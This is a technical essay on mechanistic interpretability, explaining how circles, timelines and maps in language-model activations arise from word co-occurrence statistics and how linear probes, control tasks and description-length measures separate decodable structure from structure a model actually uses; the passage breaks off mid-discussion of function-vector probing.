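# Distinguishing properties of the training data from computations a model uses

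## Structure in the data, structure in the activations, and use by the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does from the numbers and operations inside it. Much of their work is finding patterns in those numbers. In language models, the networks behind chatbots, they have found the months arranged in a circle and historical years along a curve, and they can recover the coordinates of cities with a simple formula. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces all three patterns to regularities in written language.

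Finding such a pattern does not show whether the network uses it. The pattern may reflect structure in the text, the network's later operations may depend on it to produce the output, or both. A researcher who assumes the network uses a pattern that only reflects the text will monitor or edit something that does not affect the model's behaviour.

### Layers, activations and directions

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal parameters, called weights, until its probabilities fit a very large body of text. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed, but the activations vary with the input. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer, which is one stage in a fixed sequence. A layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list that may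 contain thousands of numbers.

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

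Here h_0 is the starting vector for the token, Attn_k is what the attention part of layer k adds (mostly information from other positions), and MLP_k is what its multilayer perceptron adds (a transformation of the vector at a single position). Because each layer only adds to the vector, an early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Information can therefore pass through the whole network without affecting the output. A layer "reads" a property if its output depends on that property.

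An activation vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction is a line through that space. The dot product of the vector with the direction gives the point's position along the line. If the activations for true sentences are at one end and those for false sentences are at the other, the direction separates them. Representing a circle takes two independent directions, and a set of independent directions spans a subspace.

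Researchers usually call a property represented in this way a feature, but they define the word differently. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define it as a subspace whose meaning has to be established by further evidence. The second, weaker definition is safer here because under the first, the model uses every feature by definition.

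To find structure in a model's activations, researchers run many inputs through the model, record the vector at one layer and position for each, and examine how the vectors lie relative to one another. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) did this for the days of the week. They averaged the activations over template sentences such as "On {day}, she missed her train" to get one point per day, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven points in calendar order. The stretches of curve between the days were interpolated, not measured, and when they tested those stretches, the model behaved as if it had seven separate states and no continuous ring.

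### Training data and study text

A pattern in a model's activations can come from the training data, which shaped the weights, or from the study text, which is the set of inputs a researcher runs through the trained model. The study text may be only a few hundred sentences built from templates.

The circle of months seems to come from the training data. Karkada and colleagues show that how often two months appear near each other in text depends on the interval between them, and that word vectors learned from these counts alone form the circle.

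Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows how the text used to study a model can affect the results. They used the sentence "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock hours and seven weekdays, and found the directions along which the activations varied most. The leading direction followed the hour almost entirely, and the ring of weekdays appeared only in the second and third directions. The hours were prominent because the researchers had varied them. If every sentence had named the same time, the hour direction would have disappeared from the results, even though the model's weights were the same.

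Such accidents are easy to produce. If the true statements in a researcher's dataset happen to be shorter than the false ones, a direction that seems to track truth may track length instead.

### Four claims about one pattern

Reports of structure inside a model tend not to distinguish four claims: that the pattern is in the data, that it can be decoded from the activations, that training put it there, and that the model uses it. Each claim needs its own evidence. Numbers make a good test case because *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines several of these claims for one numerical pattern.

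Counting is enough to show that a pattern is in the data. Without using a model, Fu and colleagues tallied how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large corpus and found that the frequencies rise and fall with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

Decodability also requires that someone with access only to the model's vectors could recover the property, usually with a probe, a simple predictor fitted to the vectors. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. They then tried to predict a number's last digit (its remainder on division by 10) from each network's input vector for that number. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, predictions from the transformer's vectors scored 85. Predictions from the LSTM's vectors were no better than chance, even though those vectors carried a stronger signal of period 10.

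A construction from their proof shows how this can happen. Let r be the last digit of a number and m the part before it, so that 37 has r = 7 and m = 3, and represent the number by the value Ar + Bm. With A = 1 and B = 0.001, every number ending in 7 falls between 7 and 7.1, and the last digit is easy to recover. With A = 1 and B = 1, the numbers 19, 28 and 37 all have the value 10. The signal of period 10 is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on A, but in the second case the variation among numbers with the same last digit obscures it.

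A probe on the finished model cannot establish that training put a pattern in its activations, because random weights also preserve much of the information in their inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable one-layer network with random weights makes every pairwise AND of its inputs ("both of these are on") readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the layer's width. Sparse autoencoders break activations into items from a large learned dictionary, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that the usual scores for how interpretable those items are come out similar for trained and untrained networks.

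A comparison with an untrained network, or with one trained on altered text, can support the claim. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw that kept the overall frequencies, then trained again. The periodic signal survived in the vectors, but the remainders could no longer be decoded above chance. The transformer's ability to separate numbers by last digit had therefore come from the contexts in which numbers appear, rather than from their frequencies alone.

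A model uses a property if its later computation depends on that property, so that changing the property changes the output in the way one would expect from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that an observer could decode from information that downstream computation uses. It also cautions that showing a component matters to the output does not show what the component computes.

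Philosophers and neuroscientists have made similar distinctions. *Use and usability* (2026) places availability between convenient format and actual use, because information that is easy to decode but never passed on to other parts of the system plays no role in producing behaviour. The philosopher Harding, whose criteria are discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), requires that a system use the information *to perform a particular task*. The 2025 paper objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general. That is a fair objection to a definition of representation, but naming the task seems hard to avoid when reporting experiments, because a model can depend on a property in one task and not in another.

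Establishing one of the four claims does not always establish the ones before it. If later layers use a property, the activations must contain it in some form, but a simple probe may miss it. Training need not have created the property either, since later layers can learn to use one that a random early layer already provides.

Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranked causal questions by the kind of evidence needed to answer them. For example, observing a model that refuses some requests can show that certain activations in a layer accompany refusal, which supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer. To support the claim that changing those activations changes refusal, researchers must intervene by setting them to chosen values and watching the output, and even then the evidence covers only the conditions tested.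 The third kind of question is what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on an occasion when it complied, and Joshi and colleagues consider most answers to such questions hard to verify.

### Origin does not decide use

Calendar arithmetic shows that a model can use a pattern even when the statistics of text explain it.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. Its activations contain a circle of months, but it does not find the answer by moving six steps round that circle. The addition uses number features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and depends heavily on 28 neurons in one layer. When the researchers set those neurons to zero, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to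 24%.

Fu and colleagues found the same periods, 2, 5 and 10, by counting numbers in a corpus. Both patterns therefore have counterparts in the statistics of text, but the model uses only one of them to add.

Models do use the circle for some steps. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) changed the position on the circle at the day or month word in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the answers shifted towards the new day or month. The two results are compatible if later layers use the circle to identify the month named in the question, while the addition happens elsewhere and by other means. A claim that a model uses a structure should therefore name the step as well as the task. GPT-2 is a clearer example of structure without the matching ability. It has circles of days and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions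 and 10 of 144 month questions correctly.

### Two models and a parabola

Suppose every data point is a pair of numbers (x, y) with y = x². Two models take these pairs as input, and the first layer of each copies x and y into two activations. Model A then computes 2x + 3y. Model B instead squares x and computes 2x + 3x², without using y.

| Input (x, y) | On the curve y = x²? | Output of A | Output of B |
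|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | yes | 16 | 16 |
| (3, 9) | yes | 33 | 33 |
| (2, 0) | no | 4 | 16 |

Plotting the two activations over the data gives the same parabola in both models. The value of y is perfectly decodable in both, and their outputs agree at every data point. However, model A has no squaring operation. It treats x and y as unrelated, and the parabola in its activations comes entirely from the inputs. If the inputs were scattered over a square region instead, the plotted activations would be too. Model B does compute a square, but its output does not depend on the y that a probe would find in its activations.

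More data from the curve would not distinguish the models, because the two formulas are equal there. The models differ at the point (2, 0), where A gives 4 and B gives 16. A researcher can make the same test inside the network by running the input (2, 4) and setting the activation that holds y to zero. A's output drops from 16 to 4, while B's stays at 16.

A and B belong to the same equivalence class, Joshi and colleagues' term for a set of hypotheses that we cannot distinguish with the available interactions. They compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

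It is risky to assume that a difference visible only at (2, 0) is harmless in a deployed model, even though no such point occurs in the data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that networks with equal performance on the training set can compute their outputs in different ways and therefore behave differently on new kinds of input. The concern is stronger for interventions inside a large network, where an edit can create a combination of activations that no real text would produce. The network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works, so researchers also need to check how far an edit has moved the network from its ordinary range.

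## How word statistics produce circles, timelines and maps inside models

Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from word counts alone, without assuming anything about what a model does with months. If they are right, we should expect a circle inside a model whether or not the model uses it.

### From word counts to word vectors

The derivation applies to word-embedding models, which learn one fixed vector for each word. The best known, word2vec (2013), uses the same vector for "May" in every sentence. These models are easier to analyse because they learn only from co-occurrence statistics, the counts of how often two words appear near each other.

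Karkada and colleagues took these counts from English Wikipedia. They kept the 25,000 most frequent words, counted two words as neighbours if they stood within 16 words of each other, and gave more weight to closer pairs. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that a neighbouring pair consists of i and j. If words fell independently, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The usual measure of how far a pair departs from independence is its pointwise mutual information,

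PMI_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

which is zero for independent words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance. The theory uses a close substitute,

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

which stays between −2 and 2 even for pairs that never occur together, where PMI would be minus infinity. For moderate departures from chance the two nearly agree. If two words appear together 22% more often than chance, both measures are about 0.2. If they appear together three times as often, M is 1 and PMI is 1.1.

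The values of M for all pairs of words form the co-occurrence matrix. Training word2vec approximately amounts to finding word vectors whose dot products w_i · w_j are close to M_ij. The fit cannot be exact because each vector has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has words. With d numbers per vector, the best fit uses the d eigenvectors of the matrix with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one of these eigenvectors times the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The leading eigenvectors therefore determine the shape that a group of words forms.

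### Why a cycle in the counts becomes a circle

The central assumption is a symmetry in which M, for any two months, depends only on the time between them. January and February should then be as strongly associated as June and July, or December and January. Real text approximately satisfies this assumption. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) found that, in a Wikipedia corpus of only 17 million words, the average value of M for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation among pairs of months.

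Under this assumption, each row of the months' matrix is the row above it moved one place along. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and sine and cosine waves are always among its eigenvectors. To see why, give each month x the value cos(kx), where k makes the wave complete a whole number of cycles in a year, and multiply by the matrix. The result for month x is a weighted sum of the values of all the months, in which a month d steps away has weight C(d). The month d steps earlier has the same weight as the month d steps later, and

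cos(k(x + d)) + cos(k(x − d)) = 2 cos(kd) cos(kx).

Each such pair contributes the wave's value at x times a factor that is the same for every x, so the sum is the original wave, rescaled. A sine wave of the same frequency is rescaled by the same factor, so the two waves share an eigenvalue and enter the word vectors at the same scale. Points with coordinates cos(kx) and sin(kx) lie on a circle.

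Four seasons make a small example. Suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1.4, 0, −1.4, 0), so that list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.4. The full set is:

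| Eigenvector (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.0 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.4 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.4 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same entry for every season, so it shifts all four together without separating them. Researchers remove it by centring, which means subtracting the average of the four season vectors from each one. The leading eigenvectors are then the two with eigenvalue 1.4. Scaled to length 1 and multiplied by √1.4, they place winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84). These points are equally spaced on a circle of radius √0.7 (about 0.84). The last eigenvector adds a small third coordinate, 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle.

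The same reasoning applies to the twelve months. The association between months weakens smoothly as the interval between them grows, so the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue. The first two coordinates therefore trace a circle once a year, and the next two trace one twice a year. In the vectors Storan and colleagues computed, the median step between consecutive months was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second, compared with the 30° and 60° that perfect symmetry would give.

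### Years, places and linear decoding

Historical years differ from months because their sequence has two ends. The association between two years falls roughly exponentially with the gap between them. Karkada and colleagues also solve this case mathematically. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles, and the years form an open curve instead of a loop. The slowest waves give the curve a horseshoe shape, and faster waves, which have smaller eigenvalues, add ripples.

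Vectors learned from Wikipedia follow the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that co-occurrence for those years doesn't depend only on the gap between years. The kinks support the theory because they appear where this symmetry fails.

Places need two coordinates, and because the 48 contiguous US states do not lie on a regular grid, there is no simple formula for the eigenvectors. The researchers instead assumed that the association between two states decays with distance and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in word vectors and in two Google neural networks, the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and the small language model Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma, the researchers set aside the strongest component because it picked out states whose names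 take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, which reflects how the model's software splits text rather than geography.

These wave-like coordinates also explain why a linear probe can recover a date or a location. The probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, such as the steady increase of the year. The slow waves contribute most to this approximation, and the leading coordinates supply them. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of the best linear probe, assuming that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. Halving this bound takes roughly twice as many coordinates for a timeline and about four times as many for a map.

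They tested the timeline case on the years 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 of those years and measuring the error on the rest. The error on the fitted years fell at the predicted rate. When the probe had as many coordinates as there were fitted years, the error on them fell to zero and the error on the other years peaked, because the probe could match its examples exactly without having found the general pattern.

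Word2vec's vectors contain timelines and maps, even though word2vec doesn't perform date arithmetic or route planning. The timelines and maps that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded from a language model are therefore not surprising.

### From word vectors to language models

The proofs cover only word-embedding models. For language models, the main evidence is that the shapes are close to the predicted ones. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and found a circle of months and an open curve of years.

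The month May shows a difference between the two kinds of model. Its static vector lies off the circle because the same vector also has to represent the verb "may". In Gemma, May also lies off the circle when the prompt is the month alone, but after "The month of the year is", the distortion shrinks from layer to layer. A theory based on counts of word pairs does not explain how Gemma uses the sentence to make this correction.

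In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) give one reason why pair counts might still matter in a transformer. They averaged attention over a large corpus and found that the amount one word draws from another correlated strongly with how often the two co-occur. On average, then, a transformer mixes each word with the words that usually appear with it. Averaged attention, applied layer by layer, predicted how each word's mean activation changes through the network better than co-occurrence alone did.

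The same averages suggest when the approximation fails. Early in the training of three Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, replacing every attention head with its average did not change the quality of predictions. Later in training, the replacement made predictions increasingly worse, as the models came to rely on the particular context. Word statistics should therefore describe average activations better than the activations for any one sentence.

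Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, treat the last layer's activations and the output weights, which turn those activations into next-token scores, as free to take any values up to a size limit. They ask which values predict best. One example is the prompt "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?" and its six variants for the other days. If the correct probabilities for the answer move forward one day whenever the starting day does, the best scores depend only on the interval between the starting day and the answer, and the dot products among the activations form a circulant matrix. In this setting the output weights act directly on activations that have the cyclic pattern, so the model uses the pattern at that step. The proof leaves out the earlier layers, which in a real model would have to compute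 those activations.

Storan and colleagues extend the theory to symmetries other than a cycle. In Bach's 371 chorales, how often chords occur together changes little when every chord moves up by the same interval, or when an inversion exchanges major and minor. From this they predict that the 24 major and minor triads form two interleaved circles. The prediction matched vectors learned from the chorales with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

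Their comparison with ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, gave 0.91, but it is a weaker test because they calculated the predicted shape from similarities among ChordBERT's own activations rather than from the counts in the music. The result shows that the activations have the symmetry but cannot show that the counts produced it.

Correctly predicting where the points lie also doesn't establish what the positions between them represent. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the ring of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B also represents the time of day, so that a point between Wednesday and Thursday would mean late on Wednesday. When they moved the activation for the day along the ring in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour hardly changed. Moving the activation along a separate direction that distinguishes late from early shifted the prediction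 by one to two hours.

Karkada and colleagues hold that models use these shapes, citing work on addition and on deciding where to break a line of text. Their own experiments do not test this claim.

### Deleting the months' own counts

The months form a circle even without the counts of month pairs. Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, as if the months occurred independently of one another, and left the rest of the 25,000-word matrix alone. When they computed vectors of 1,000 numbers each, the months still formed a circle in the right order, though the fit left out May because it has a second meaning. The dot products between months came close to the deleted values.

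"December" and "January" end up with similar vectors because they appear near similar words, even if they never appear near each other. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Vectors with as many numbers as there are words could reproduce the zeros for pairs that never appear together. Shorter vectors can keep only the strongest patterns in the matrix, and the seasons are one of them.

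The researchers assume that each seasonal word is most frequent at a particular time of year. How often two such words co-occur then depends only on the gap between their peaks, so the months are a small part of a much larger circulant matrix, whose eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The deletion always changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words it barely changes the leading eigenvectors.

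A smaller experiment supports this account. With the month pairs still deleted, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, did not recover it.

A structure in the data can therefore be spread over many words that do not name it. A model trained without any sentence that mentions two months would probably still learn the circle, so a researcher who wanted a model without it for comparison would also have to alter the seasonal vocabulary in the data.

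### Experiments that change the training text

Karkada and colleagues could edit a table of counts and recompute the vectors. Doing the equivalent for a language model means changing the text and training again, which used to be impractical for most researchers. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the effect of such a change without retraining in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*.

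They tested whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with the place that appears most often alongside Obama in its training text, regardless of what the sentence means. For each subject, they compared the term that appeared with it most often to the term that ranked second, adjusting for how often each pair occurred. They also included sentences with a different meaning, such as "Safari was sold to" alongside "Safari is a product of". In BERT-base, an early language model, ranking first raised a term's chance of being the model's answer by about 18.5 percentage points. The effect was close to zero in untrained models with random weights.

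The effect varies widely around the average, depending on the kind of fact. Across 25 versions of BERT, it was about 58 points for capital cities but only 2 for places of birth, the subject of the Obama example. The method also assumes that the researchers observed everything that influences both the counts and the predictions, and they cannot confirm this from the data.

Open models have since made the direct experiment practical. The developers of OLMo 2 released its training data and intermediate versions, so others can resume training from one of those versions with the next batch of text altered. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this for facts that the original model first learned in the chosen batch. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, they replaced every document in the batch that mentioned both Paris and France.

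Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either term stopped the learning completely, but this affected 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% for the first replacement. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the replacements had not made the model worse in general.

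As with the deleted months, the obvious co-occurrences contribute, but much of the result remains without them. The reasons may differ, however. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest one possible explanation is that OLMo had already trained on earlier batches, which could contain the same facts. Another is that chains of documents link the two terms indirectly. Their experiment shows that certain documents helped cause a behaviour, but it does not identify the internal structure involved, because they did not examine the model's activations.

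Fu and colleagues, who also retrained models on altered text, did look at the vectors. Besides drawing every number at random, they tried milder changes. When they swapped the numbers in one passage for those in another, which kept the sequences of numbers but broke their link to the surrounding words, the probe's score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29, where 0 is chance. When they allowed only one number in each passage, so that the model never saw two together, the score fell to 45. Both the surrounding words and the other numbers nearby therefore contributed to the score.

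Word2vec vectors learned from the same original text scored only 29. The transformer extracted more of this structure than a model of word pairs could, so the theory of pair counts can only partly explain numbers.

They also trained two of these transformers further on addition with six and nine digits. The one first trained on the original text improved much faster than the one first trained on randomly drawn numbers. The decodable digits may have helped, but drawing numbers at random had also removed everything else the text conveyed about particular numbers.

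## Linear probes and what their accuracy shows

Many claims about what language models represent are based on the scores of probes like those Fu and colleagues fitted to number vectors. One example is the claim that a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about what a high score shows.

### Fitting a probe

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test whether language models represent how many times a letter occurs in a word. For each letter and each count with enough examples, they took 1,000 words from Wiktionary and put them into prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". They ran the prompts through a model and recorded the activations at every layer. If a word spanned several tokens, they used the activations at its last token.

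They then fitted a separate probe for each layer. Barez and colleagues give the general form of a linear probe as

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the activation vector, W is a matrix of fitted weights and b is a list of fitted constants. When the property is a category, W has one row per category, and the dot product of h with a row gives that category's score. The function g turns the scores into probabilities. Fitting the probe means adjusting W and b to make the correct categories as probable as possible on the labelled examples, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Datta and colleagues left out b and took the count with the highest score as the prediction.

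The probes were fitted on 70% of the words, with 15% used to decide when to stop training and the remaining 15% used to measure accuracy. Accuracy was above 80% at most layers in every model.

For a quantity such as a year or a latitude, g leaves the result unchanged and the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0.

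A probe's test examples must be independent of the examples used to fit it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded activations while models reasoned step by step. They labelled an activation positive if copying it into a run where the model answers immediately produced the correct answer. Activations from the same chain of reasoning resemble one another, so they never split a question's activations between fitting and testing. Accuracy would have been misleading because only 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B were positive, and a probe that always predicted negative would be right 83% of the time. They instead reported how often a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The average for Llama was 0.84, where guessing gives 0.5.

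A probe's weights do not always point along the direction in which the property varies. Suppose one activation is the property plus noise, h₁ = y + n, and another is the noise alone, h₂ = n. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which equals y exactly. It gives h₂ as much weight as h₁, although h₂ on its own contains no information about y. This is why Mehrafarin and Konstas used the average activations of the two classes, rather than the probe's weights, to alter the model's activations.

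### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe also learns from its labelled examples, so high accuracy may be due to the probe more than to the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines this problem for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words have the same tag nearly every time they appear. If a probe can identify the word the model is processing from the activations, it can memorise a tag for each word without finding any representation of grammar.

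"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on random ones. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. If "dog" gets the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising them word by word.

As an example, suppose that a test text has 100 words, that 90 of them also occur in the training text, and that there are five equally common tags, so a guess is right one time in five. Three imaginary probes might score as follows:

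| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only memorises words | 82 | 92 | −10 |
| Only reads the part of speech | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| Can do both | 95 | 92 | 3 |

On the random tags, the memorising probe gets all 90 familiar words right and guesses 2 of the other 10 correctly. On the real tags, it gets only 80 of the familiar words right, because some of them, such as "love", change their tag with the sentence. The probe that can both memorise tags and identify the part of speech has low selectivity even though it has found the part of speech, so low selectivity doesn't show how a probe reached its score.

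Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by just 0.1 percentage points.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that probes on that layer rely on it more.

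If so, selectivity depends on how clearly the activations identify the word as well as on how much the probe can memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a probe that uses a fitted prompt instead of a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels.

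### The information was already in the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that there is no real difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the answer. They defined the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between the tags T and the activations R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

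Here H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a word's tag before seeing anything, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left after seeing the activations.

A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's tags than the sentence itself does. Under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence. A perfect probe would then measure how fully sentences determine their tags, which is a property of the language rather than the model.

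On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because a probe's errors make it underestimate the information. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising words. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their more complex probe often tagged names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, and suspected that the probe itself had combined separate signs of plurals and of names. Pimentel and colleagues took the same errors as a reason to use a still better probe.

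The information argument is sound, but it doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. If a network stored only a serial number for each sentence, someone with a complete list of sentences could recover each sentence from its number, but a linear probe or a later layer could do very little with it. Pimentel and colleagues accept that models may make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous way to measure this.

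In principle, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's tag as a static vector for that word. In one experiment, however, probes extracted more information from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In English, uncertainty about the tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with static vectors. In Turkish, the static vectors did better, with 0.23 bits of uncertainty remaining compared with 0.36 for BERT. Results like the Turkish one occur because the probes are imperfect and fitted to limited data.

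The two positions may differ less in practice than in theory. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that random controls on the labels and random controls on the activations are equivalent for choosing a probe.

### Measuring ease of extraction in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that accounts for the effort a probe needs. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover every label.

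If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. With 45 equally likely tags and no probe, each tag takes 5.5 bits. A probe that gives the right tag a probability of 0.9 reduces this to 0.15 bits. However, Bob does not have the probe at the start, so the total must include the bits needed for him to obtain it.

One method sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe. She and Bob then fit identical probes to the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next block, and fit them again. The total length is

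L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probability that the probe fitted to the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next. If a few examples are enough to learn the property, most blocks are cheap and the message is short.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

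| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousands of bits, real tags | Thousands of bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At the input layer, before ELMo has used any context, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity is negative. The real tags still take fewer bits, presumably because similar words tend to share a tag and a probe can learn this from few examples.

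A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. The bit counts also stayed stable across ten probe designs, while accuracy did not. This stability matters because the dispute over selectivity is largely about which probe to choose.

### Control tasks in current research

Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report control tasks, and researchers still build them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, assigns random part-of-speech tags to words the way Hewitt and Liang did.

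Datta and colleagues decided against using a control for memorisation when probing for character counts. No word appears in both their training and test data, so memorising a count for each word would not help a probe at test time. They add that a token's identity does not reveal its spelling, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

Testing a probe on words absent from its training data rules out memorisation of those words. According to Hewitt and Liang, the best possible score on a control task is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance on the rest, so with no shared words the best possible score is chance. But the probe could still use other shortcuts. Words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one, so a probe that detected length could beat chance without any representation of the letter count. A probe given only the length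 of each word would show how much of the accuracy length explains.

Chance accuracy can also be higher than it looks, as Nadaf (2026) found in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. The study covers function vectors, directions that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its activations. Nadaf fitted nonlinear probes to activations from six models to see whether the answers could be decoded, then tested the probes on new inputs. A prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens.

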